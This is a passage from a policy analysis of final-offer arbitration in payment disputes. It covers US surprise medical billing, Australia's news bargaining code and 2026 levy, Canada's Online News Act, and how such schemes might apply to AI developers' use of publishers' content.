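Courts have been less willing to intervene in individual awards. Judges in California and Texas dismissed insurers' suits against HaloMD in 2026 because the Act limits judicial review (Becker's ASC, *No Surprises Act under attack by payers*). When insurers don't pay, courts mostly leave enforcement to CMS (Bloomberg Law, *Employers, Insurers Call for Agency Help on Surprise Bill Arbitration*). In October 2026, Frank Pallone, a Democratic congressman who co-wrote the Act, introduced a bill to replace arbitration with a set payment based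 on median in-network rates.

### Designing for many small claims

A fee that the loser pays deters weak claims only if the filer might lose. In the $630 case, with an arbitration fee of $600, a provider who wins 85% of the time gains about $280 on average by filing, before paperwork, while one who wins half the time loses $90. Filing is profitable if the chance of winning is above 59%. The threshold was 68% before June 2026, when the government cut its own fee from $115 to $15 per side. *Five Problems With No Surprises Act Arbitration and How to Fix Them* (Duffy and White, 2026) explains that the agencies expect the cut to raise the number of disputes by about 30%, but expect other changes in the same rule to at least halve ineligible filings. A former federal official said in Tradeoffs' *How the No Surprises Act Solved One Problem and Created Another* (2026) that the changes come from proposals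 made in 2023, when the backlog was the main worry.

Duffy and White suggest that Congress allow higher or tiered filing fees, since current law lets the agencies recover only their costs. But high fixed costs deter small filers more than large ones. The agencies estimated that paperwork would cost the two sides a combined $857 per dispute. A doctor who bore half of that would lose about $150 on average by filing the $630 claim alone, even with an 85% chance of winning. A company that files thousands of claims can spread the cost and automate the work. Hoadley and Watts find that many small local practices do not use the process at all. A fee that rose with the amount claimed would discourage extreme demands without shutting out small claims.

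Batching has a similar problem. It saves work when the claims are sound, but it also makes weak claims worth filing. If the doctor's company filed 25 such visits in one batch and the arbitrator decided them all together, the company could gain $11,250 and would risk a fee of at most $1,125. Filing would be profitable with any chance of winning above about 9%. The June rule lets providers batch up to 50 bills.

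An AI licensing law could lead to disputes on this scale, because a developer may have used works by millions of authors, photographers and small websites. A medical award covers only past bills, and after the 90-day pause the same two sides can dispute the next ones. There would be far fewer cases if one body could take to arbitration a single rate for all its members and for future use. The law would also need a simple test of who can claim. Insurers challenged the eligibility of 42% of medical disputes in late 2025, and in an AI dispute only the developer may know whether it used a given work.

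In New Jersey's police disputes, each side struck names from a list of arbitrators, which protected against one-sided ones. In medical disputes, the insurer can object to the arbitration company the provider proposes, but has to do so case by case across an enormous caseload. If the government assigned every case at random, a company that was generous to providers would have to share the extra filings with its competitors. Paying arbitrators a salary that did not depend on their caseload would remove the incentive to attract filings. Chartock and Whaley propose certifying companies for limited periods, with renewal depending partly on how well they use price data.

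The benchmark has anchored insurers' offers much more than providers'. Insurers offer roughly the benchmark, while CMS reports that providers often base their offers on past payments, including out-of-network ones. Hoadley and Watts see little sign of the offers converging after more than three years. Still, the choice of reference price seems to matter. In New Jersey's scheme for medical bills, doctors' billed charges served as an anchor. The median award there in 2019 was 5.7 times the in-network price, and even insurers' winning offers were 1.76 times that price, according to *Researchers*, an article in the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive about a study that Chartock co-wrote. New York told its arbitrators to consider the 80th percentile of billed charges. Two companies that arbitrated there chose the provider's offer in 96% of their later federal cases, compared with 84% overall,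 although providers may have picked them for that reason.

Washington State instead gave its arbitrators data from actual insurance claims, and had fewer than 150 cases a year before the federal Act took effect. This is only one state, and other factors may have kept the number low, but neither side could set that reference price alone. If an AI law let developers calculate a benchmark from their own licences, publishers would have the same complaint as the doctors. A developer could sign cheap licences for archives it hardly uses, and each would pull the median down as a ghost rate does. Weighting each licence by how much the developer uses the content would prevent this, if someone independent could check the usage logs.

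## Australia's news bargaining code, 2021 to 2024

Australia's news bargaining code, a law to make online platforms pay for news, took effect in March 2021. By November 2024 the government had not applied it to any company, so, unlike the American law on medical bills, it had produced no arbitration awards. Google and Facebook still signed more than 30 deals with Australian publishers, largely to keep the government from applying the code to them. The code is therefore good evidence of what a threat of arbitration can do, but it provides no evidence on whether final offers converge.

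### Why the regulator wanted final offers

*The Australian News Media Bargaining Code* (Lee and Molitorisz) traces the code to 2017, when the government needed a few senators' votes to relax its limits on media ownership and agreed in return to an inquiry into Google and Facebook. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) ran the inquiry and found in 2019 that publishers could not reach readers online without the two companies, and so could not bargain for a share of the revenue their articles helped to earn. The government first asked for a voluntary code, but the *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (Parliament of Australia, 2021) records that the ACCC soon thought a voluntary agreement on payment unlikely. With advertising also falling sharply in the pandemic, the government ordered a compulsory code in April 2020.

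The ACCC considered letting publishers withhold their news jointly, and also considered a fund financed by fixed fees from the platforms. In its *Q&As* (2020), published with the first draft of the code, the ACCC objected that a fund would make the government decide what news was worth and how to divide the money, and that a larger share for one publisher would mean a smaller share for another.

The ACCC chose final-offer arbitration partly because the price was hard to set. Google and Facebook earned some money from advertisements beside news, but the ACCC thought much of the benefit was indirect, such as a reputation for carrying Australian news, users who came for it and the data those users left behind. A final-offer arbitrator only has to judge which of two figures is more reasonable, without putting a figure on these benefits. The ACCC also expected final offers to be quicker and to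 "discourage ambit claims", an Australian term for inflated opening demands. Edwards quotes that phrase in *ACCC adopts CRA's recommended negotiation and arbitration framework*, an article from Charles River Associates, the economics consultancy that had suggested final offers to the regulator. News Corp Australia, a publisher that stood to be paid, attached a report by the same consultancy to its comments on the draft, *Mandatory News Media Bargaining Code* (2020).

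This is Stevens's argument again, and the licence dispute showed a problem with it. If nobody can tell what news is worth to Google, the offers are likely to be far apart, and the arbitrator would have to choose between two extremes. The ACCC's reason for choosing final-offer arbitration is also a reason to expect poor awards, and the choice makes most sense if the aim was to avoid awards altogether.

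### Whom the code covers

Under the Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Act* (2021), a platform has no duties until the Treasurer designates it and names the services covered. The Treasurer must consider whether the company has much more bargaining power than Australian news businesses, and whether its deals with publishers have already made "a significant contribution to the sustainability of the Australian news industry". The company gets at least 30 days' notice before designation.

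Publishers register with a different body, the media regulator ACMA, which must accept any corporation that passes its tests. The corporation's revenue must exceed A$150,000 in the latest year or in three of the last five years. Each outlet it registers must exist mainly to produce news of public significance, operate mainly in Australia for Australians, follow professional editorial standards and be independent of the people it covers. A registered publisher can bargain over its other news too, including sport and entertainment.

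The parties bargain over payment for "making available" news, which the Act defines to include reproducing an article, showing an extract or linking to it. An AI search tool that displays extracts could fit this definition, but training a model on articles without displaying them is much less likely to.

### From notice to award

The Act sets a deadline for nearly every step:

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
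|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The publisher gives notice of the issues, and both sides must negotiate in good faith | 3 months |
| Mediation | ACMA appoints a mediator, and both sides must take part | 2 months, or 4 if both agree |
| Arbitration notice | Only the publisher can give it | Once every 24 months for each service |
| Panel | The parties choose a chair and two others, or agree on a chair alone; ACMA fills any gaps from its register | 10 business days |
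| Start | The chair fixes the day | Within 5 business days of the chair's appointment |
| Information | Each side may make one request to the other | Request within 5 business days of the start, answer within 10 more |
| Final offers | Each side submits one lump sum covering two years | 10 business days after the start, or after the last day for answering a request |
| Comments | Each side may respond to the other's offer, and the ACCC may submit neutral facts and economic principles | 5 business days for the parties, 10 for the ACCC, 5 more to answer the ACCC |
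| Award | The panel chooses and gives written reasons | 35 business days after the last of these deadlines |

If every step takes the full time allowed, the award comes about nine months after the first notice, in line with Lee and Molitorisz's estimate. A challenge to an information request can add four weeks and an extended mediation another two months, and a small newspaper is less able than Google to wait that long.

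In the Alabama experiment, negotiators settled more often when they filed their offers first and talked afterwards. The ACCC's draft would have allowed this, since the parties could settle at any time before the decision. Under the Act, the parties can end an arbitration by agreement only until one of them has handed over information that the other requested. Information comes before offers, so two sides that make full use of the procedure see each other's offers only after they can no longer end the arbitration. The rule probably exists to prevent a publisher from starting a case just to get a platform's data, but it also removes the period in which the laboratory evidence suggests that final offers help most.

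The panel must accept one of the two lump sums unless it thinks both are highly likely to do serious harm to the supply of news in Australia or to consumers. Suppose a newspaper asks for A$30m, the platform offers A$1m, and the panel would itself have awarded A$12m. A panel that picks the nearer offer must award A$1m, even if it thinks this would close the newspaper. It could change the award only if A$30m would also do serious harm, perhaps by driving the platform's service out of the country. It would then adjust the more reasonable offer until it no longer harmed the public. According to the memorandum, this is expected to happen very rarely.

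If one side files no offer, the panel takes the other side's, subject to the same test. A platform therefore gains nothing by staying away, as OpenAI stayed away from the Danish mediation. The maximum penalty for refusing to bargain in good faith or to pay an award is the greatest of A$10m, three times what the platform gained or, if a court cannot work out the gain, 10% of its Australian turnover for a year.

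When choosing, the panel must weigh what the news is worth to the platform, what the publisher gains from appearing there, each side's reasonable costs, and whether the payment would be an undue burden on the platform's business. The draft had left out the publisher's gain and the platform's costs, and Google and Facebook had called the arbitration unbalanced. The panel must also consider the imbalance in bargaining power. According to the memorandum, it can do so by imagining the deal the two sides would have reached without that imbalance. A panel that does this could not just copy the prices in existing licences, because the platforms' bargaining power may have lowered those prices too. This makes the award harder to predict than a salary set by baseball arbitration.

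### Rules against retaliation, and ways out

A platform could avoid paying a publisher by showing less of that publisher's news. The Act therefore bans a designated company from treating publishers differently because they registered, asked to bargain, went to arbitration or were paid. The ban applies to how the company crawls, indexes, shows or distributes their articles on any of its digital services, including those the minister has not named. But a company that stops showing news from every publisher treats them all alike, so the ban does not protect publishers from a complete withdrawal.

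Any platform and publisher can also agree that the code's bargaining and arbitration rules will not apply between them, and a designated platform can make a standard offer to registered publishers. A standard offer stays open for 60 days and lasts two years, and a publisher that accepts it gives up the right to arbitrate for that period. The government intended standard offers to spare small publishers the cost of negotiating. Both options let a platform pay on its own terms, and for a product it chooses, provided that it pays enough publishers.

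### February 2021

In response to the July 2020 draft, Facebook said it would stop users sharing news, and Google said the code would affect its search and other services, according to the Parliament of Australia memorandum. In January 2021 Mel Silva, the head of Google's Australian business, said the bill left "no real choice but to stop making Google search available in Australia". *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Bill*, a Parliamentary Library briefing (Dearman and Pyburne, 2021), quotes her statement and adds that other platforms would be eager to take Google's place. Microsoft soon endorsed the code and promised to invest more in its search engine, Bing, if Google left. Google changed course and began paying publishers for articles in a new product, News Showcase.

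Facebook, which had less reason to fear a rival, carried out its threat. On 18 February, the day after the bill passed the lower house, it blocked news without further warning. Australians could not see or share news from any country on Facebook, Australian publishers could not post articles, and nobody abroad could see Australian news there. Josh Frydenberg, the Treasurer, negotiated with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, by text message, phone and video. On 23 February Frydenberg announced that Facebook would restore news and that the government would amend the bill. iTnews' *Australia's landmark media code clears parliament* described many amendments that favoured the big technology companies. The bill passed both houses on 25 February, according to Australian Competition Law's *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Act*.

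Lee and Molitorisz list the changes Facebook obtained. Two months of mediation became compulsory before arbitration, instead of the one day in the draft. The ban on treating publishers differently no longer applied to differences in price, or to better placement that a publisher had negotiated. Facebook had argued that without these exceptions it would have to pay every registered publisher or carry no news. The most important change required the minister to consider a company's existing deals before designating it.

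Without that duty, a deal with one publisher would only have spared the platform arbitration with that publisher. Because of the duty, each deal also made designation less likely, which reduced what the platform could expect to pay everyone else. As an invented example, suppose that designation would lead to A$300m in awards, that signing a large newspaper group would cut the chance of designation by 20 percentage points, and that signing a small website would cut it by a tenth of a point. The first deal is then worth up to A$60m to the platform and the second about A$300,000, whatever the articles are worth. The amendment therefore gave platforms a reason to give the earliest and largest payments to publishers whose complaints would influence a minister.

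### More than 30 deals

Google had signed deals with some smaller news groups, including Private Media and Schwartz Media, while the ACCC was still drafting the code. It reached agreements with the big commercial groups, News Corp, Nine and Seven, in early 2021. Facebook had a first deal, with Seven, by 24 February.

The Australian Treasury's *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022) reviewed the code's first year. Google had 23 agreements and Meta, Facebook's parent company, had 13, counting a joint deal for many country newspapers once. Google had signed deals with eight of the nine major news organisations on the review's list and all 14 of the smaller ones. Meta had signed deals with seven of the nine but only five of the 14. The review listed only publishers with at least one deal, so these shares overstate how much of the industry was paid.

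The publishers kept the terms secret, even from the review. The best available figure comes from Rod Sims, who chaired the ACCC while it designed the code. In May 2022 he estimated that the deals had provided over A$200m. He was well placed to know but had an interest in the code's success. For comparison, Nine's revenue in 2020 was A$2.2bn. The national broadcaster, the ABC, told the review that the money had paid for 57 regional posts. Guardian Australia had hired more than 40 journalists, though it did not attribute all of those hires to the deals.

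Treasury judged that the deals were "highly unlikely to have been made without the Code". Much of its evidence came from publishers who had been paid and so had reason to praise the law, but the timing of the deals supports Treasury's conclusion. In early 2020 the ACCC saw little chance that the platforms would agree to pay. Google's deals began in June, two months after the government announced a compulsory code. The law may not be the reason for all of the payments, since Google's agreement with News Corp is global.

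Events after the law passed also suggest that the threat caused the deals. Meta told SBS, the public multicultural broadcaster, in July 2021 that it would not negotiate, and it appears to have stopped making deals in the second half of that year. Meta said its budget was limited, but by then it had signed the largest commercial groups, and the Treasurer had not designated anyone. In 2021, Lee and Molitorisz doubted that the threat would still help smaller publishers once the government and the biggest media companies had turned their attention elsewhere.

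The publishers with the biggest deals never needed the code's procedures. ACMA had registered 34 news businesses by November 2022, but News Corp, Nine, Seven, the ABC and Guardian Australia were not among them. Treasury expected most of the deals to expire within two or three years and said the next round of deals would arguably be a critical test of the code. Meta later refused to renew its deals, and the government turned to a levy.

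### Secret prices

Many who wrote to the review complained that nobody outside the deals could judge whether the code was achieving its purpose. Australian Treasury officials replied that Parliament had deliberately chosen private agreements, that such agreements normally include confidentiality clauses, and that publishers valued those clauses. The officials did not address how this secrecy affected publishers who were still bargaining. Google told the review that some small publishers had rejected offers based on "comparable market deals". Those publishers could not check whether the offers were fair because, unlike Google, they did not know the prices in those deals.

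Arbitration would have helped only the publisher that used it. A publisher could have asked the platform for information during the case, but the platform could have withheld trade secrets, and the publisher could not have used what it learned for anything else. The panel's reasons go to the parties and the ACCC, and the Act does not require anyone to publish them. So an award would not have helped other publishers predict the next one, whereas in baseball each salary does. Treasury suggested that the government consider whether to let the ACCC demand information about the deals, but this would not necessarily have informed publishers.

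### Small publishers

The commercial radio industry's association reported that 90% of its networks had failed to get a deal with Google and 95% with Meta. The Act excludes publishers below the revenue threshold. It also excludes partnerships and other unincorporated publishers, because the national parliament relied on its constitutional power over corporations. Arbitration also favours publishers who can afford it. The ACCC suggested that an arbitrator might cost A$800 to A$2,000 a day. At the higher rate, three arbitrators working for 30 days would cost A$180,000. The publisher's half, A$90,000, would be 60% of a year's revenue for a business that only just qualified to register. In its memorandum, the government assumed that 100 to 200 publishers would take part and that only 20 could afford to bargain and arbitrate alone.

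Treasury answered that the code exists to correct unequal bargaining power and does not guarantee every publisher an income. Google added that some lifestyle magazines and city guides had asked for unreasonable sums. Both points have some merit, since a publisher whose articles add little to a platform would also get little from an arbitrator. But they do not explain why Meta refused to negotiate with SBS or The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Google paid both, and Meta gave no reason for refusing.

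Small publishers did better when they bargained jointly. Country Press Australia won deals for its members from both Google and Facebook, and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity, negotiated one with Google for 24 small publishers. Both groups relied on separate permission under competition law, because the code protects joint bargaining only in talks with a designated platform. A government could grant that permission without an arbitration law, though without one the platforms might have had less reason to negotiate.

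### The minister's discretion

The Act does not specify how many deals, or how much money, amount to a significant contribution. Sims told senators in March 2021 that the platforms would need agreements with, at a minimum, the ABC, SBS, the three biggest news organisations and some smaller groups. Meta fell short of that standard because it had no agreement with SBS, but it was not designated.

Several publishers wanted a clearer test or none at all, and others wanted a regulator to decide. Treasury thought the vague test was useful because a company that does not know how many deals are enough may sign more than it needs to. Treasury also feared that requiring a minister to say which publishers deserved deals would threaten press independence.

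The vagueness may have worked that way while the threat was fresh. But it also left the decision to designate a platform to a politician who depends on the publishers for coverage, and publishers who already had deals had reason to oppose designation. Several of those who wrote to the review believed existing agreements contained clauses that would end them if the government designated the platform. Treasury used this as an argument against making designation easier. If the clauses exist, each deal weakened the threat of arbitration for publishers without one, because carrying out the threat would have cost the largest media companies the income from their deals.

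### What the money was for

The code does not require publishers to spend the money on journalism. Treasury argued that a fair price for news is not a government grant, and that in a market without unequal bargaining power nobody would tell publishers how to use their revenue. A publisher might also do more for its journalism in the long run by paying off debt. This position is consistent, but the ACCC justified the law on different grounds. It acknowledged that bargaining power is unequal in many industries, and justified acting on news alone because democracy needs strong and independent media. The government thus relied on the public benefit of news to decide who should be paid, but on ordinary commercial principles to avoid attaching conditions. Lee and Molitorisz note that a lump sum adds to the problem because it gives the publisher little reason to produce more news.

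The platforms' most basic objection was that they owed publishers nothing, because they sent readers to publishers' sites through links that publishers were free to block. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, told a Senate inquiry that making Google and Facebook pay for links would break a fundamental principle of the open web. Parliament met part of this objection by replacing the draft's flexible payments, which could have included a charge for each click, with a lump sum. It also required arbitration panels to consider how publishers benefit from the platforms.

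The code limited how far a platform's benefit to a newspaper could offset what the platform paid. If the platform's links brought a newspaper A$10m in revenue, and the newspaper's articles were worth A$4m to the platform, a strict balance would require the newspaper to pay A$6m. Treasury confirms that the drafters deliberately ruled this out, so the platform's best possible result is to pay nothing. Treasury accepted that some publishers might receive little or no money from arbitration.

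Lee and Molitorisz think Facebook's withdrawal of news in February 2021 further exposed the imbalance in bargaining power. It could equally suggest that news was worth little to Facebook. Both can be true, because the side that needs a deal less has more bargaining power. This would have made a panel's task awkward. The Act required the panel to consider the imbalance, and the memorandum suggested imagining a negotiation without one. But if Facebook had more power because it could do without news, the panel would have had to set a price by imagining a Facebook that needed news more than the real one did.

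## When the platform can leave: Canada, Meta and Australia's 2026 levy

An arbitrator can set the price of news on Facebook only while Facebook carries news. Facebook removed news in Australia for about a week in 2021, which was too short to show how much a lasting withdrawal would harm either side. Facebook has carried no news in Canada since August 2023.

### Canada's Online News Act

In June 2023, Canada's Parliament passed the Online News Act, which was modelled largely on the Australian code. A publisher can start bargaining with a platform, and the two then have 90 days to negotiate, followed by 120 days of mediation. If they still disagree, either side can ask for final-offer arbitration, and a panel of three has 45 days to decide.

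The main difference from Australia is that no minister has to designate a company. The regulations cover any search or social media company with global revenue of at least C$1bn and 20 million monthly users in Canada, which meant Google and Meta. Such a company must bargain unless the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, exempts it for having made enough fair deals of its own.

Canada's automatic test meant publishers did not have to wait for a politician to act, but it also made dropping news more attractive to platforms. In Australia, Meta could carry news, pay the publishers it chose and hope that the Treasurer never designated it, whereas in Canada merely carrying links to news brought it under the Act. In August 2023 Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada, and had still not restored it three years later.

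The government had estimated that Meta would owe about C$62m a year under the draft regulations. Leaving seems to have cost Meta much less. Weeks after the block began, Reuters reported, citing two firms that track app use, that Canadians were opening Facebook as often as before and spending as much time on it.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, found that after a year Canadian news outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. Little of it moved elsewhere, so their engagement across all social media fell by about 43%. Roughly 30% of local outlets had become inactive on social media. A newspaper with many subscribers probably lost less income than these engagement figures suggest, while a local site that found most of its readers through Facebook may have lost more.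 In a call for repeal published in the Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026), the writer argues that short videos and influencers' commentary have replaced reported news on the two platforms.

### Google's payment

Google had also said it would remove Canadian news from its search results. In November 2023 it instead agreed with the government to pay C$100m a year, rising with inflation, in return for an exemption from bargaining. The CRTC granted the exemption in October 2024 for five years. The government had estimated that Google would pay C$172m a year under the draft regulations, so the threat to leave may have saved Google around C$70m a year, although the two figures may not be directly comparable.

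A new body, the Canadian Journalism Collective, divides the money mainly by how much journalistic work each outlet pays for. With Google exempt and Meta gone, nobody has used the final-offer stage, so Canada, like Australia, has no awards to learn from. Canada ended up with something close to the fund that the Australian regulator rejected in 2020, and Google negotiated the amount with ministers.

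The Act is still law, but its future is uncertain. In August 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested that the government might replace or rescind it (Unpublished, *Carney suggests he's considering rescinding Online News Act*). *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections* (Osman and Patriquin, 2026) reported that by January 2026 the government had "no intention" of repealing or changing it. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had objected to the Act ahead of a review of North America's trade agreement, and the government was still in talks with Meta (The Canadian Press, 2026). In the summer of 2026 Greer's office said that a pending trade deal would include "digital trade alignment", a phrase that Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, thought could have significant implications for Canada's digital policy.

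### Why Australia did not designate Meta

In March 2024, seven months into the Canadian block, Meta announced it would not renew its deals with Australian publishers. It said news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. In *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*, opposition senator Henderson (2026) accused Meta of breaking the law, but the code did not require a company to bargain unless the Treasurer had designated it.

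Meta's deals had been worth about A$70m a year, out of A$200m to A$250m for all deals under the code, according to widely reported estimates that the Australian Treasury repeats in *News Bargaining Incentive* (2025) but could not verify. The paper explains that designation would not have brought the money back. The code can apply only to a platform that carries news, so if Meta had responded by removing news, there would have been nothing to negotiate or arbitrate. Every Australian publisher would then have lost its Facebook readers, including small ones that Meta had never paid.

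Rod Sims, the former ACCC chair, wanted to keep arbitration and close the gap by law. Henderson calls the proposal a "deeming provision", under which the code would treat a large platform as publishing news whether or not it did. This would have kept Meta in arbitration. But the panel has to weigh what the news is worth to the platform, and news that a platform doesn't carry is worth nothing to it. Unless Parliament had also rewritten the criteria, Meta could have offered close to zero and had a good chance of winning.

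### The levy as a sum

The government instead chose a tax, the News Bargaining Incentive, which Parliament passed on 20 August 2026 and which took effect a week later. It applies to any company group that earns over A$250m a year from digital advertising in Australia and runs either a social media service with more than 5 million monthly users there or a search service with more than 10 million. Google, Meta, TikTok and Microsoft's LinkedIn are expected to pay it.

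The terms changed repeatedly in the last three weeks. The draft applied a 2.25% rate to all Australian revenue. Ministers narrowed the base to digital advertising and raised the rate to 2.5%, and a last-minute amendment raised it to 2.75%, as CCIA's *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) recounts. Several news reports of the law's passage, including SBS News' *Australia's new media bargaining laws put pressure on tech platforms* (2026), still give the rate as 2.5%. The minimum number of deals rose from four to six to eight. The limit on how much one publisher's deal can count fell from 25% of the charge to about 17%, then returned to 25% after the publishers Nine and News Corp objected (AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026)).

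KPMG's *Australia* (2026) sets out how the final version works. Suppose a platform earned A$2bn from Australian digital advertising in the base year, two years before the year of the charge. The charge is 2.75% of that, or A$55m. Each dollar the platform pays a large news group reduces the charge by A$1.50, and each dollar it pays a small or medium one (turnover below roughly A$50m) reduces it by A$2. The platform must have deals with at least eight news groups to get any reduction. No group's deal can reduce the charge by more than a quarter, here A$13.75m, so payments to a large group stop counting after about A$9.2m.

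| What the platform does | Paid to publishers | Charge still owed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs no deals | A$0 | A$55m | A$55m |
| Signs eight equal deals with large groups | A$36.7m | A$0 | A$36.7m |
| Signs three large deals at the limit and five small ones | A$34.4m | A$0 | A$34.4m |
| Signs eight equal deals with small groups | A$27.5m | A$0 | A$27.5m |
| Signs seven equal deals with large groups | A$36.7m | A$55m | A$91.7m |

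Income tax, which the table leaves out, strengthens the incentive. The Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive* confirms that a company cannot deduct the charge from its taxable income, whereas it can deduct ordinary payments to publishers. If the platform pays Australian company tax at 30%, the A$36.7m of deals costs it about A$25.7m after tax, less than half of the A$55m charge. The Assistant Treasurer, Daniel Mulino, said a platform without deals pays 50% more (Australian Treasury, 2026), which is the figure before tax.

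The platform owes all this whether or not it carries news, so removing news, which freed Meta from the Canadian Act, would not change the Australian charge. To escape it, the company would have to close its social media or search service to Australians, or shrink it below the user threshold. The two published summaries of the law differ on when closing would end the charge. KPMG says the charge applies if the service ran at any time in the financial year, while the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026) says it depends on whether the service was running on the last day of the company's reporting period.

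### Who sets the price

An arbitrator decides what one platform pays one publisher, based on evidence about those two. The levy sets what a platform pays if it signs no deals with publishers, and leaves the platform free to choose which publishers to pay.

That makes the result of failing to agree unusually predictable. In the licence dispute, optimism about the arbitrator's decision could leave no price that both sides would accept, but here the charge is 2.75% of a known sum. A deal also saves the platform money at almost any price. Paying a large publisher A$4m takes A$6m off the charge, and paying it A$5m takes off A$7.5m, so the platform gains from the higher price until its payments have used up the whole charge.

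Publishers compete for a fixed amount of money. In the example, a platform that deals only with large groups needs to spend A$36.7m in total. It has little reason to care who gets the money, as long as it signs eight groups and stays within the 25% limit. It could give four large groups the maximum and sign token deals with four small ones, unless the tax office treated the token deals as avoidance. A publisher whose articles are worth a lot to the platform has no way to prove it. The eighth publisher to sign has some bargaining power, because without it the platform loses the whole reduction, but the platform can usually replace it with another small publisher.

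Publishers as a group would do better if the platforms refused to deal. The government passes all the money it collects to the news industry, so in the example publishers would share A$55m instead of A$36.7m. But no single publisher has a reason to turn down a deal. Suppose one with 10% of the industry's eligible editorial staff rejects a A$4m deal, and the platform pays the extra A$6m charge instead of making a deal with another publisher. The first publisher's share of that A$6m would be about A$540,000, since a tenth of the fund goes to grants and staff numbers largely determine how the rest is divided.

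The levy comes closest to the fund that the ACCC rejected in 2020 in how it distributes money. The government divides the money by counting journalists, with extra weight for small and regional outlets and those that serve diverse communities. Media researchers at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) criticised the rules for letting large firms that have already signed deals also claim early from the levy money. A group of small publishers quoted by PIJI, a journalism research body, wanted a quarter of all the money from deals and the levy reserved for small and medium-sized publishers.

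Mulino estimated that the industry would receive A$200m to A$250m a year from deals, or A$350m to A$400m from the levy if the platforms signed none, according to an Australian Government transcript from early August. Those figures assumed a rate of 2.5%. At 2.75%, the same platform revenue would yield A$385m to A$440m from the levy, or roughly A$260m to A$290m from deals if they were all with large publishers. The opposition had pressed for the increase because the earlier estimate was no higher than the value of the 2021 deals. The levy therefore probably gives publishers about what they received before Meta stopped paying, with modest growth.

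### Reactions in Australia and Washington

Publishers changed their minds as the terms changed. On 3 August News Corp Australasia's executive chairman, Michael Miller, complained that the narrower revenue base would "gut the incentive" to make deals (AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash* (2026)). Miller welcomed the law after it passed, as did Country Press Australia, whose president said the best outcome would be deals rather than the collection of a charge (AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026)).

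AdNews reported that the White House had called the draft "foreign extortion". At the ministers' press conference on 3 August, a journalist told Mulino that Meta considered the levy a breach of Australia's trade agreement with the United States. Mulino answered that it was consistent with all of Australia's obligations, according to the Australian Government transcript. CCIA, a trade group that represents Meta and Google, argues that the agreement forbids governments from making an advantage, such as a lower tax, conditional on buying local content. It also objects that a charge on platforms that carry no news has no meaningful connection to whether they benefit from news.

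The second point is partly right. To stop platforms from avoiding payment by dropping news, Australia had to charge them whether or not they carry it, so it can no longer defend the charge as a fair price for the articles they use. Treasury now justifies the charge mainly by the public value of journalism and the loss of advertising to large platforms. Those are reasons for a tax, and they would apply equally well if Facebook had never shown a news story. An arbitrated price is easier to defend as payment for something the platform uses.

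Two American lobby groups, Americans for Tax Reform and NetChoice, asked the US government to open a Section 301 investigation, which can lead to tariffs. *Australia says Big Tech news tax would withstand US trade probe* (Maguire, 2026) reports Mulino's reply that the law "would stack up" because it covers any platform above the thresholds, including TikTok. A company that cannot avoid the charge by dropping news may still avoid it if its home government makes the law too expensive to keep, and Canada faces similar pressure.

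No platform seems to have announced a deal under the law by early December 2026. Mulino said in August that several were waiting for the final text. The government requires platforms to finalise deals before their financial reporting period ends, which for Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, is 31 December. If they act like baseball players negotiating salaries, many of whom settle just before figures are due, any deals will come late in the month.

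### Which AI developers could leave

The levy does not apply to most AI developers. The law covers search engines that use a language model to summarise their results, so Google pays on its search advertising even where an AI summary appears above the links. It excludes services that rely solely or mainly on language models, which would include chatbots such as ChatGPT. Mulino said the government had deliberately kept AI separate and would deal with it through a copyright review.

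If a country imposed arbitration on AI developers, they could leave in several ways. The easiest is to stop using that country's news, as OpenAI did with the Danish publishers' articles. A chatbot without Danish newspapers is worse at answering questions about Danish politics, but it can still write code and translate letters, so most customers would hardly notice. This works only for future use, because a developer can't easily remove articles from a model it has already trained. If a law charged for past training, the developer would have to pay or withdraw the model.

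Withdrawing a product from a country is more costly, but AI companies have done it. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the data protection authority objected to it, and Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union in 2024 over regulatory uncertainty. What a company gives up depends on how it earns money there:

- OpenAI and Anthropic would lose subscriptions and business customers, who would move to a rival and might not come back. In a country of Denmark's size that is a small part of their revenue. In a market the size of the EU or the United States it would be very hard to bear.
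- Google, Microsoft and Meta could switch off an AI feature in one country and keep their search, software or advertising businesses there. A law aimed only at the AI feature would be easy for them to avoid, while one that reached the whole company would not.
- A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download may have no office, customers or revenue in the country. It gives up nothing by staying away, and people there can go on using the model.

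A levy like Australia's would suit the first two groups better than the third. If a developer had revenue of A$300m a year in a country and made A$60m in profit, a 2.75% charge on revenue would cost it A$8.25m, and it would still profit by staying. Arbitration awards have no such ceiling, and if awards to a hundred publishers came to A$70m, the developer would lose money by staying. Australia's panels must consider whether a payment would be an undue burden on the platform, but each panel considers only its own case. A legislature that wanted arbitration for AI could cap the total a developer owes at a share of its local revenue, and charge that share to developers that drop the country's content while still selling there.

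## Publishers' content in AI systems: the Danish, Council of Europe and British designs

Australia's levy excludes chatbots, but three other designs could apply final-offer arbitration to AI developers' use of publishers' articles. A Danish expert group suggested a pilot in September 2025, and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly called for a compulsory scheme in April 2026. A 2024 British Act already lets the competition regulator impose one side's offer on the largest digital companies. None of the three appears to have produced an award against an AI developer.

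### Denmark's pilot for the press

Danish copyright law lets the parties ask for a mediator when licence talks fail, but a company can stay away, as OpenAI did in 2025. According to a parliamentary question that the culture minister answered in May 2024 (Kulturministeriet, 2024), the ministry had already acknowledged difficulties in mediating with technology companies and was considering a change to the rules.

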